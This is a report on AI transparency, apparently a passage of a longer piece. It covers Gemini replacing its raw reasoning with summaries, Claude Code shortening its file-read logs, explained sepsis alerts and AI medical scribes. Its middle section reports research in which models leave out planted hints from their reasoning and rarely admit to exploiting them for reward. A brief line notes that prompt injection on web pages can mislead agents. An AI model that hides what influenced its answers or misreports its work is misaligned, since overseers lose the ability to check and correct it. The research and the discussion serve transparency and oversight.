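Google's staff accepted much of the criticism. In *Massive Regression*, an early reply said the summaries clearly lacked the depth developers needed to debug prompts and check Gemini's assumptions, and a product manager for the API promised notice of future changes and asked users to help improve the summaries. The manager explained the decision only by saying that product teams sometimes have to weigh a lot of pros and cons.

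Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, gave the fullest answer in *Massive Regression*. Kilpatrick called the value of raw reasoning "clear" and said it was reasonable to want it in the API too. Kilpatrick also said the summaries were "purely cosmetic", because Gemini still reasoned in full and Google produced the summary afterwards. Kilpatrick acknowledged reports that the new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at certain tasks, but treated this as a separate problem.

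Kilpatrick defended the summaries in the Gemini app as a real improvement, because the app was meant to be a universal assistant and the share of its users who did or would read the reasoning was "very small". He said Google had previously kept the raw reasoning in AI Studio because developers needed it, and that bringing it back there was "something we can explore". In the meantime, Google would work on the summaries, which let developers use software to follow a model's reasoning at scale. He could imagine raw reasoning eventually becoming a critical requirement for all AI systems, as models use more tools and people need to trace what the models did.

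Kilpatrick gave no figure for the share of app users who read the reasoning and didn't explain how Google had measured it. The claim that very few do is plausible, since fewer than one in ten users of the news app Blendle looked at the reasons for its recommendations, and people rarely open the sources cited in AI search. But in June 2026 Kilpatrick put the app's audience at 900 million users a month, so if even one in a thousand read the reasoning, that would be 900,000 people. Some of them posted in the thread, including the subscriber who wanted to check custom instructions. That subscriber was using Gems, a feature of the consumer app, and reported cancelling a paid subscription.

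Low readership is a good reason to hide the reasoning by default, but a weak reason to remove it. Many people in the thread asked for a switch between the summary and the full text. Kilpatrick never explained why Google couldn't offer one, even to the developers whose case he had accepted.

### Keeping the text from rivals

Some users suspected that Google instead wanted to stop competitors from training on Gemini's reasoning. Training one model to imitate a stronger one is called distillation. Raw reasoning is useful for this because it contains the intermediate steps as well as the result. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that a Llama model distilled from R1 beat OpenAI's o1-mini on all but one of the benchmarks tested.

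The concern was realistic. OpenAI had cited competitive advantage in 2024, and in February 2026 Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to obtain Gemini's full reasoning. That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs.

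These disclosures came nine months after the change to AI Studio, so they don't show what Google was thinking in May 2025. But Google removed the raw reasoning first from the API, where software can collect text in bulk, and only later from AI Studio, which fits the suspicion. A switch would also have been an easy way to please both kinds of user, unless Google had some reason to keep the text from everyone. Google therefore probably acted partly to protect itself from rivals, though it neither confirmed nor denied this in its replies in the thread.

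Other considerations may also have mattered. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of raw reasoning, and that R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" for one simple planning problem. His cynical explanation for OpenAI's original decision to hide raw reasoning was that people would have noticed how incoherent it was.

If Google did want to protect the raw reasoning, it would have trouble keeping its promise to improve the summaries because, as one forum user pointed out, any detail that helps developers also helps competitors. Users suggested compromises, such as showing raw reasoning in AI Studio but not in the API, or showing it only to customers who had proved their identity. Either would make bulk copying harder, although the fraudulent accounts Anthropic found suggest that determined rivals can get around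 some checks.

Google seems to have kept the summaries instead. Its API documentation still described them in September 2026, and by then it covered Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Whether the text shows what the model "truly thinks"

Researchers can test whether reasoning is faithful by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question. The researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and the model switches to C. If its reasoning discusses only the chemistry, it has left out what probably changed the answer. The score is:

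faithfulness rate = (switches to the hinted answer in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all switches to the hinted answer)

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports scores of 25% for Claude and 39% for R1. Anthropic also found that when training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models weren't clearly better. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

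R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost double its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that DeepSeek may have updated the model, and that the two teams judged acknowledgement differently. The difference in judging could matter a great deal, because judging Young's own cases a second way raised the average from 69.7% to 82.6%. The results therefore can't provide a reliable percentage for Gemini, which wasn't among the 12 models. But they show that omissions are common, since even the best model failed to mention the hint in about one case in ten.

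The forum users' claim about candour has better support. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint.

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
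| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning often revealed an influence that the answer left out, and the reverse almost never happened. The size of the gap is less certain, because the search words for some hints included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily appear in a long passage of reasoning unrelated to the hint. The words for the professor hint, such as "professor" and "expert", are less likely to appear by accident, and the reasoning-only share for that hint was 38.7%. An answer may also omit the hint because it is short. Even so, this is decent evidence that someone who reads only the answer misses a lot of what the reasoning reveals.

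Planted hints are artificial, but researchers have found similar problems without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model might answer "Yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" and give reasoning for each. It also found cases where the reasoning left out important parts of a decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that models sometimes make a mistake in their written working and still reach the correct answer without writing down the correction. This is common in multi-step maths problems, where a model may rely on memorised knowledge instead of the steps it shows.

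How much the answer depends on the written steps also varies. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether they affected what the model wrote next. It concludes that how much the reasoning matters depends on the difficulty of the task.

Raw reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. Raw reasoning can also help with debugging. If the model settles on the wrong Friday in its reasoning, the user has found a likely cause of the problem and can test it by giving the exact date. But if the reasoning looks fine, something else may still have influenced the answer. Raw reasoning is therefore better for finding a misread request than for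 confirming that the model followed every instruction. A model could write that it will follow the user's instructions and then ignore one, so the subscriber who wanted that reassurance would still need to check the answer.

A summary adds another step at which information can be lost. Kambhampati compared it to a teacher who solves a problem with many false starts and then explains the solution in the way students will find easiest to follow. That explanation may well teach the subject better, but a developer looking for an error often needs to see the false starts.

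### Visible reasoning in 2026

By 2026 the main commercial assistants offered at most a summary of the model's reasoning, and some showed it only if the user asked. In April, Boris Cherny of Anthropic (bcherny on Hacker News) explained that the coding assistant Claude Code was skipping reasoning summaries to reduce delays. Users could turn them back on in the settings. Willison (2026) added a similar option for Claude Opus 4.7 to a developer tool in *llm-anthropic 0.25*. Google's *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese version of its developer guide, warned that summaries might be empty, for example if the developer had switched them off or the reasoning involved images.

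| Product | Reasoning available to users | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with o3-mini | Edited summary | February 2025 |
| Claude Code | Summary, if the user turns it on | April 2026 |
| Gemini API | Summary, sometimes empty | June and September 2026 |
| Open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's and Qwen's | Raw reasoning | March 2026 |

Access to raw reasoning can differ between models from the same company. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning of the models in ChatGPT, but Young could read it in full for GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model. Once people can run a model on their own computers, the company that made it has little control over what they see, so open-weight models are the obvious choice for developers who need the full text. One user in the Gemini thread planned to run a model locally if Google didn't bring back the raw reasoning.

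Recent complaints resemble those of 2025, although some are now about losing the summaries rather than the full reasoning. In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a developer reported that summaries for Gemini 3 Pro Preview had suddenly stopped arriving through one way of calling the model but still arrived through another. A Hacker News user replied to Cherny's explanation by asking for the actual reasoning, which would avoid the delay of writing a summary. Others worry about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. A short summary may not show that malicious text on a web page has misled an agent, or that the agent is stuck in a loop the customer is paying for.

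## Claude Code: hiding which files the tool reads

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI coding agent, which reads and edits a software project's files for a developer. It used to name each file it read, but in January 2026 an update replaced the names with counts such as "Read 3 files". Anthropic wanted to reduce clutter and reported that most users preferred the result. But some developers complained, because they had relied on the names to notice when the agent was looking in the wrong place, and a count doesn't help with that. By mid-February Anthropic had restored the names in an optional mode and made them appear briefly while the agent is reading. The complaints are good evidence that these developers found the names useful, but weak evidence of how many other users missed them.

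### What the running log is for

Many developers use Claude Code in a terminal, a window that displays plain text. If a developer types "Raise the refund limit to $200," the model might search the project for "refund" to find the relevant code, then open three files, change a line and run the tests. Each of these steps is a tool call, a request that Claude Code carries out before returning the result to the model, which uses it to select the next step. A log lists the calls as they happen, so the developer can interrupt and correct the model.

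The log of file reads is a more reliable record than a model's visible reasoning, because the program itself logs each call. If the log lists payroll/refunds.ts, the agent very probably opened that file. The log doesn't show why, though, and its list of files can be incomplete, because the agent sometimes reads a file with a general-purpose command instead of the dedicated Read tool. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), an update on 28 January made Claude prefer the dedicated tool.

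### From file names to a count

*Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026) compares the display before and after version 2.1.20. In one example, the old display listed package.json, tsconfig.json and README.md separately, each with the number of lines Claude had read. The new one showed only the number of files, and users had to press a key to see the rest. Searches changed in the same way. The new display showed "Searched for 1 pattern" and left out what the agent was looking for.

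Anthropic released version 2.1.20 on 27 January without announcing in the release notes that file names would disappear. The notes mentioned "collapsed read/search groups" only to explain that these would use the present tense during a task and the past tense afterwards. The user dinp told bcherny they had felt like "the only person going crazy" over the missing names, and suggested including instructions in the product for getting them back.

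### Anthropic's case for less text

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, defended the change on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. He mainly argued that sessions had become too long for the old display. When Claude Code first came out, its model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but Claude Opus 4.6 often worked for minutes, hours or even days. This could fill a terminal with too much text, and Cherny said users often complained about it. Terminals also make it hard to emphasise what matters, because they have only one font size, some don't fully support colour and some display text very slowly.

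Cherny's answer was progressive disclosure, which shows the most relevant information first and lets the user ask for more. Anthropic's staff used the new display for over a month before its release. Cherny said this produced an experience "most users preferred", although it "missed the mark" for some.

He gave no figures and didn't say whether "most users" meant staff or customers. Staff may not be representative of customers, since they know the tool well and may get new models early. Customers got Opus 4.6 on 5 February, nine days after the display changed. If staff were already using that model during the test, they probably had less need to check which files the agent was reading.

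Longer sessions are also a reason to show at least the first few files, because a model that works unattended for hours can waste far more time after a bad start, even if better models make fewer wrong turns. Cherny accepted that people still needed some understanding of what the model was doing. He thought Anthropic might be able to hide more as models improved, but not yet.

### Why developers wanted the names

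The most specific complaint in the discussion with Cherny came from a chief technology officer who works across a large business's code. Files containing the word "payment" or "onboarding" might belong to different parts of the business, and at least once a day Claude started in the wrong one. The officer wanted to see what Claude was reading in the first three seconds and then switch to another task, and didn't need the log after that.

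In the refund example, a project might have a file called store/refunds.ts for customers and another called payroll/refunds.ts for staff expenses. A developer who sees "payroll" can stop the agent at once. With the new display, both mistakes and correct choices appear as "Read 3 files". Suppose the developer makes 20 requests a day and spends three seconds checking the file names for each one. Those checks take a minute in total, which is well worth it if they prevent even one ten-minute detour. For a developer who never checks, the file names are only extra text.

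Progressive disclosure works badly here because people need a reason to open the details. A file count doesn't give them one, since it looks the same whether or not the agent is on the right track. One user asked bcherny what they were supposed to do with knowing how many files Claude had read. The count could also be misleading, because until a correction on 1 April the summary could report "Read N files" when the agent had only listed folder contents (Anthropic, 2026).

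Cost was another objection. Users either pay for tokens, the units of text a model processes, or have a usage limit. One person told Cherny that seeing the file names had let them interrupt Claude and add missing context, which saved thousands of tokens. Another wanted to know which lines of each file Claude had read, not just the file names.

Showing file names can also help with security. A developer who asked the agent to change a button's colour would want to know if it opened a file of passwords. But the log is a weak defence, because the agent may already have read the file by the time its name appears. Blocking access is safer, and Anthropic lets users block chosen folders.

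A shortened log can even help an attacker. Until April, Claude Code didn't show the full text of a multi-line command if its first line was a comment, which the computer ignores. Someone could have hidden a harmful instruction below a harmless-looking comment. Anthropic fixed this by displaying the whole command. In October it applied a similar rule to the list of recently blocked actions, where users can no longer approve an action unless they can read all of it. These changes suggest that progressive disclosure can reasonably hide the details of routine steps, but that users should see everything relevant when they have to make a decision.

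Some users wanted less text than the new default. One told Cherny that Claude Code should have an option to hide all the code it writes, because summaries, plans, logs, decisions and questions were enough. Another user had no complaints and praised the team's frequent small improvements. Even a critic who wanted more detail assumed the short display probably suited many people.

### A quieter "verbose mode"

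Claude Code already had a verbose mode, which displayed much more detail than the default. Cherny changed this mode to show the paths of the files Claude read but leave out the model's reasoning and some other output. The next release would also remove the full output of subagents, the helpers that Claude starts for parts of a task. Users could still see everything by pressing Ctrl+O. Cherny did not add a new setting for file names because he wanted to avoid very specific settings, and he thought this arrangement would satisfy everyone.

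Many people in the discussion rejected it. Some may have confused it with the old verbose mode, because Anthropic had kept the name. One developer pointed out that renaming a button confuses people less than changing what it does. Others understood the change but still found the mode too verbose, or wanted to choose exactly what to display. The user skywhopper told bcherny that the mode wasn't the same as the old display, and that people who had wanted a truly verbose mode had lost that as well.

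At least one user who had tried the new mode thought it worked "pretty well", but complained that Ctrl+O showed extra detail for only the last four messages. Cherny blamed slow terminals for the limit and offered to raise it to between 10 and 20. Judging by the discussion, the new mode restored the file names but was hard to discover and poorly named.

Some developers built their own solutions. Sawers describes claude-devtools, a free program that reads Claude Code's session logs on the user's computer and reconstructs which files Claude Code read, searched and changed. Its creator wanted "full observability without the noise". Sawers was writing for Tessl, which makes tools for coding agents and so has some interest in the subject. Even so, someone who builds a replacement probably cares more about the missing information than someone who only complains about a new design.

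A smaller modification, *Show File in Collapsed Read*, adds file names to the summary line. When Claude has read more than three files, the modification adds only the last name and a count. According to its documentation, Claude Code already had the names but dropped them from the display when it finished reading.

| Display | What users see when Claude reads three files |
|---|---|
| Before version 2.1.20 | Each file's name and the number of lines read |
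| Default from 27 January 2026 | "Read 3 files" |
| Revised verbose mode | Each file's path, with less other detail than in the old verbose mode |
| Default from 17 February 2026 | The name of the current file during reading, then "Read 3 files" |
| *Show File in Collapsed Read* | "Read 3 files", followed by the three names |

On 17 February, Anthropic came close to what the technology officer had asked for by showing the current file or search pattern below the summary line while Claude was working. The next day it fixed a problem with long file paths in narrow windows by cutting off the start of the path, so that the file name stayed visible. Users who watched the first few seconds could now notice if Claude was looking in the wrong place, but if they looked away, they would still come back to only a count.

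### Too little text or too much

Progressive disclosure is harder for blind developers to use. In the same discussion with Cherny, a screen-reader user who runs technology at an accessibility company wrote, "I lost the ability to trust the tool." The user explained that a screen reader speaks text one line at a time, so they can't glance at a log. The old display had given them a useful amount of detail, but the new default gave too little, and verbose mode also made them listen to reasoning, subagent transcripts and whole files.

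A screen reader speaking 300 words a minute would read "Read 3 files" in under a second and three file names in a few seconds. Reading the contents of those files, at 1,000 words each, would take ten minutes. A sighted user can scroll past the contents almost instantly, so a design that only annoys them can be unusable for someone who relies on a screen reader.

Cherny replied that the revised verbose mode would solve this. The user asked whether a screen reader in that mode would read out only the file paths, as before, or other text too, and whether anyone on the development team used a screen reader. The request was for a simple setting to turn file paths and search patterns on or off.

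Screen-reader users had other problems with Claude Code. In March, Hinderer (2026) complained in *Call for commenting on GitHub about a Claude Code inaccessibility issue* that the tool drew its own cursor, which screen readers couldn't easily follow, so people editing a prompt didn't know where they were in the text. Three earlier reports of the problem had been closed and locked. The user who had complained to Cherny found OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, slightly worse than Claude Code, because it made the screen reader repeat text and read out odd symbols.

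Anthropic announced a separate screen reader mode on 20 July, according to Agentpedia's *Claude Code screen reader accessibility guide* (2026). Anthropic says in *Use Claude Code CLI with a screen reader* that it developed the mode "with and for screen reader users". In this mode, Claude Code prints plain text in order, labels each kind of message, turns menus into numbered lists and sounds a bell when it needs attention. It also keeps the terminal's real cursor where the user is typing, which addresses Hinderer's complaint.

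This is much better than asking blind users to choose between two displays designed for sighted people. However, they have to turn the mode on themselves because Claude Code doesn't detect screen readers. The mode labels tool activity, but Anthropic doesn't specify in its guide whether those lines include file names, which was the original request.

### Later changes to the log

Anthropic hid more details in other 2026 updates. In March it began combining searches of connected outside services into a single line, such as "Queried" followed by the service's name. In June it stopped listing individual files in a notice about Claude's saved memories, except in verbose mode.

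In April Anthropic added an optional focus view for people who want very little text. It shows the user's request, a one-line summary of the tool calls with the size of any edits, and Claude's final response. Because users in this view see only Claude's last message, Anthropic then had Claude write more self-contained summaries. These are easier to understand, but they also make the user more dependent on Claude's own account of its work. If Claude reads the wrong refund file and doesn't realise it, its summary is unlikely to mention the mistake.

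### How many people missed the names

*Show File in Collapsed Read* counted 184 reactions, roughly equivalent to likes, on the GitHub issue about the missing names. Anthropic collects bug reports and requests on GitHub. By comparison, an unofficial *Cluster tracker* of complaints about Claude Code counted about 800 reactions to eight issues about the visibility of subagents' work, and 5,405 to requests to support AGENTS.md, an instruction file that other coding agents use.

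The missing names therefore drew far fewer reactions than the AGENTS.md request, though that request dated from April 2025 and had more time to collect them. Neither number shows what share of users cared, since some will have fixed the problem with verbose mode and others may not have realised the change was deliberate.

The timing of the complaints also makes them hard to interpret. Users may have expected to see file names as a basic feature, but any change to a familiar tool annoys some users, so part of the anger may have been about habit. The technology officer's account of daily wrong turns is more persuasive than general complaints about the design because it describes a specific use that the change took away.

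Anthropic could show file names to a random half of users and compare how soon each group interrupts the agent, how many tokens their tasks take and whether the finished code is right. Claude Code already asks some users to rate their sessions, so Anthropic could compare satisfaction too. More interruptions alone wouldn't show a benefit, since developers might stop the agent when it was doing the right thing. Counting how many people turn on verbose mode would be less informative, because it would miss those who don't know what the mode does.

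### Other agents and longer sessions

Users of Cursor, a rival coding tool, also noticed when file names disappeared. In the forum thread *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, one person took the missing names for "arbitrary file read failures" and went back to version 2.2 as a result. A missing name doesn't necessarily mean that the tool failed to read the file, and Cursor's staff investigated the problem as a possible display fault. They suspected an add-on that made many tool calls.

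By May, some Claude Code users had a broader concern. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on workshops in London, where some developers felt pushed out of programming as they watched agents produce code for hours or days. They also complained that Claude Code no longer displayed its reasoning. In April, bcherny had justified hiding the reasoning by saying that most people don't look at it. The summary doesn't give the number of developers who felt this way, and workshop attendees are probably more engaged with the tool than most users.

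Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, told Bloomberg that the system was "incredibly secure". These developers were worried about more than security. An agent can stay within its permissions and still spend a day changing the wrong refund system, and the developer remains responsible for the code.

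## Hospitals: what clinicians say about explained sepsis alerts

A mistake in a hospital can do far more harm than a coding agent's mistake, so hospitals are a good place to test Pasch and Ha's suggestion that explanations matter more in fields such as healthcare. The best-documented product is TREWS, which warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Clinicians who used TREWS said they trusted it mostly because they had seen it work and because colleagues and researchers vouched for it. They didn't think knowing how it had produced a particular alert would change their decisions. There is still a good case for explanations in hospitals, based more on accountability than on satisfaction.

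### How TREWS explains an alert

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Using five years of records from three hospitals, the model learned to combine a patient's history and current measurements into a risk score. If the score is high and the patient shows a sign of organ trouble, TREWS raises an alert. A doctor can then confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrives.

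To help explain the alert, the page lists the measurements that went into the model, with their values, and puts a star beside the most important ones. TREWS works out importance by swapping the patient's value for the average one:

importance of a measurement = size of the change in predicted risk when the average replaces the patient's value

Suppose TREWS puts a patient's risk at 60%. If the patient's lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in sepsis, were average, the risk would be 35%. If their heart rate were average instead, the risk would be 55%. Lactate therefore has an importance of 25 points and heart rate 5, so lactate is more likely to get a star, which the doctor sees without the point value.

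The stars come from the model itself, whereas the news app Blendle based its reasons on separate rules of thumb. But a star doesn't show whether a value raised or lowered the risk. If two measurements carry much the same information, swapping one at a time can also make both look unimportant.

### What 20 clinicians said

Between October 2018 and April 2019, Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed community hospital. All 20 preferred TREWS to the hospital's previous sepsis alert, a pop-up based on fixed rules. One doctor called the old alert "irritating" because it kept telling staff to reorder the same blood test even after they had ruled out sepsis.

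Most of the clinicians couldn't say how TREWS differed from the old system, and some wrongly assumed TREWS also checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits. This didn't discourage them. Some were curious about the model, but one doctor thought it was "more than enough" for clinicians to know that TREWS used machine learning.

Clinicians had learned what to expect from TREWS by watching how it performed with different kinds of patient. Many had started using it because a colleague or department head recommended it, or because they had read how the developers tested it. One emergency doctor wanted to know about the patients in those tests and "whether that group looks like the patients that I'm treating". Clinicians also liked being able to question the developers and adjust the alerts to suit their unit.

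The clinicians' doubts were mostly about how people would use the system. Several feared that colleagues would stop thinking for themselves, or that regulators would push doctors to treat patients they didn't believe had sepsis. Clinicians also worried about alerts that came before any visible symptoms. To act on those, they said they would want evidence from a clinical trial, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later learning the patient had sepsis.

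Clinicians were too busy to explore the starred measurements much, so the interviews provide less information about them. The interviews are reasonable evidence that these clinicians could manage without an explanation of the model's calculations, but weak evidence about whether a quick, clear reason for each alert would help.

Clinicians could also usually check a TREWS alert at the bedside, because after early feedback the developers had made the system wait for signs of organ trouble. A doctor who finds the patient confused and short of breath has less need of a star. Bedside checks may help less with the current product, which can flag sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. When an alert comes earlier, there is less to see at the bedside, so the doctor has to rely more on the system's reasons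 or its record.

The findings also warrant caution because the interviews covered one hospital, where staff had unusually close contact with the developers, and the interviewers were research assistants who knew the system. One of the paper's authors, Suchi Saria, also founded Bayesian Health, which now sells TREWS.

### How often clinicians responded

Henry and colleagues also give two years of usage figures from this hospital and four others. TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of the alerts, and on 73% within three hours. Henry and colleagues say the usual response rate for such systems is between 6% and 45% of alerts. In 2023, staff at one large US health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from a rival product, the Epic Sepsis Model, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary.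 The sources probably define a response differently, but the gap is large.

Clinicians often responded to an alert without agreeing with it. They confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they judged (roughly 10,700) and didn't in the other 17,400. This fits the interviews, in which clinicians described TREWS as a "second pair of eyes" and said they would follow their own judgement if they disagreed with it. Over-reliance is still possible, since some of the confirmed alerts may have been wrong.

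*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that among 6,877 patients with sepsis, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1) when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences. But response times were not randomized, and doctors may have been quickest to confirm sepsis in patients who were easier to diagnose and treat.

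These figures don't show whether the stars helped, because no comparison group received alerts without them. TREWS differed from older systems in many other ways, including its accuracy and the effort its developers put into working with staff.

### What clinicians ask of newer tools

The TREWS interviews are more than seven years old, and clinicians have since become much more familiar with AI. In more recent feedback, many clinicians still ask for "transparency", but they use the word to mean at least three things: evidence that a tool works, a reason for its output about a particular patient, and an account of the model's inner workings.

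*Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, a 2025 interview study, covers the VOCAL-Penn score, which estimates the risk of surgery for people with cirrhosis. One clinician had confidence in the score because "I feel like I understand the model", and explained that it included the variables they thought were relevant. That is closer to recognising sensible variables than to following the calculation, and the two are easily confused. Other clinicians asked how the developers had built the score and which patients they had tested it on.

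*An Evaluation of Clinician and Informatician Perspectives on Medication Harm Risk Prediction*, a September 2026 study of tools that predict harm from medication, found that clinicians considered it critical for trust to know how a tool generates its risk scores. But they were generally willing to adopt a tool once it had shown a benefit for patients or saved time. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a 2025 review, found that some professionals blamed poor trust in sepsis alerts on a lack of transparency, but also on false alarms and low precision, which a better explanation wouldn't fix.

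People may ask for more explanation before they have used a tool than afterwards. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022), researchers interviewed hospital staff before building a sepsis alert, and the staff wanted to know how the model was developed and which factors went into its predictions. The TREWS users, who had months of experience with the tool, seemed less concerned. The two groups were asked different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

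The most direct trust scores come from a survey, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026). It showed 39 nurses and doctors five synthetic patients whom a model had marked as likely to deteriorate, each with three kinds of explanation. One scored how much each measurement contributed to the prediction, another showed which changes would have lowered the predicted risk, and the third gave a rule such as "if heart rate is above 92 and breathing rate is above 20". Participants rated on a five-point scale whether each explanation had increased their trust in the model and their understanding of it. They reported that all three kinds increased both, and they gave the highest ratings to the contribution scores, which resemble a more detailed version of the TREWS stars.

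These clinicians spent an average of 48 minutes on the survey and received a $50 gift card. A doctor on a busy ward rarely has that long to study explanations. Another 23 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and they may have been less interested in explanations. Brown and colleagues also chose only cases that an expert considered high-risk. Participants therefore never saw a confident explanation of a false alarm, so the survey can't show whether the extra trust would be deserved.

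| What clinicians want | Example | What TREWS offered | Link to use or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the tool works | Did it work on patients like mine? | Published tests, colleagues' advice, months of use | Users gave these as reasons for trusting TREWS |
| A reason for this alert | Why this patient, and why now? | Starred measurements | Higher stated trust in Brown and colleagues' survey, but no measured effect on use |
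| An account of the inner workings | How does the model calculate risk? | Training sessions and a button for questions | TREWS users didn't see it as necessary |

The link with evidence is the best supported of the three, but it also relies on what clinicians said about their own motives. Research on sepsis models doesn't provide more direct evidence. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, counted 64 studies that reported explanations. Most described how the model behaves in general rather than helping clinicians decide about one patient, and few showed how an explanation would change what clinicians did.

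Bayesian Health (2026), the company behind TREWS, announced in May that US regulators had cleared the product, which it described as the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to get this clearance. Saria told Healthcare Brew, in *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor*, that after flagging a case "we transparently summarize why this patient was caught". The hospital leaders quoted in the company's announcement don't mention these summaries. One, from University of Rochester Medicine, praises the tool's "high rate of accuracy", and another, from Cleveland Clinic, stresses rigorous evidence and a good fit with clinical work. Companies pick such quotations to sell their products, so they are weak evidence of what bedside staff think.

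### Linking an AI note to the recording

Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. Abridge, which makes one, offers an explanation feature called Linked Evidence. According to Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence*, a clinician who highlights text in the note sees the matching passage of the transcript and can play the original audio. Abridge (2025) calls its auditability features "crucial" to keeping clinicians in control.

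This is like a source link in AI search, but the clinician is better placed to use it. They were at the consultation, so they may notice a suspicious sentence, and the link takes them to the exact words instead of a long web page.

For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and had AI models look for errors in the resulting 565 notes. They confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of the notes, though the figure ranged from 28% to 97% depending on how strict the checking was. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. A clinician who highlighted such a sentence would probably find the patient describing a symptom and see the mistake at once.

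Other errors are harder to catch this way. Some notes recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had only suggested it and later withdrew the suggestion. A link might lead to the original suggestion and make the sentence look well supported. Omissions are even harder to catch because there is no text to highlight. They made up 23.1% of the failures that Fox and colleagues confirmed, and between 54% and 86% of the errors in several earlier audits.

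For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used Abridge in routine care. The clinicians edited their drafts for accuracy, legal protection and billing compliance, among other reasons. One complained about something in a note, saying "I don't even know where it took it from". Linked Evidence should show clinicians the source of such content. Another clinician said that the AI turned "possibly" into a definite diagnosis.

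Yet the improvements these clinicians asked for didn't include source links. They wanted more accurate transcription, more cautious wording, shorter notes and access to the patient's earlier records. They may have been satisfied with the existing links, or they may not have used them. Abridge's instructions begin in its own web editor, whereas these clinicians used a version built into the hospital's record system. The researchers had also asked mainly about edits, and a clinician who can fix a sentence from memory doesn't need to look up its source.

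Checking every sentence would take too long. If a doctor sees 20 patients a day and each note has 30 sentences, spending five seconds on each sentence would take 50 minutes, which could use up much of the time the scribe saves. Checking three sentences per note would take five minutes. Fox and colleagues found that failures were concentrated in a few areas, including allergies and medication, so those would be sensible places to start.

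It isn't clear how much clinicians check AI-written notes now. Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes completely unedited, but they may have read those notes carefully and found them correct. In another set of 356 notes, 94.7% had no significant errors, though errors in a few of the others could have caused serious harm. Trials of AI scribes don't show whether links help. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working, and its main outcome was time spent on notes. Testing the links would require giving every doctor the same scribe but only half of them the links.

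### Why accountability is a separate reason

In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a 2026 account of using Epic's scribe, cardiologists warn that a clinician who signs a note written by the software "remains fully responsible for what is signed". Their scribe once turned the heart drug nebivolol into a Dutch sentence meaning "patient reports no fun". Nobody needs a recording to spot that error, but a clinician may need one to catch a plausible wrong dose. It seems unfair to hold clinicians responsible for a note without giving them a practical way to check it, even if they rarely use that option and wouldn't rate the product any higher for having it.

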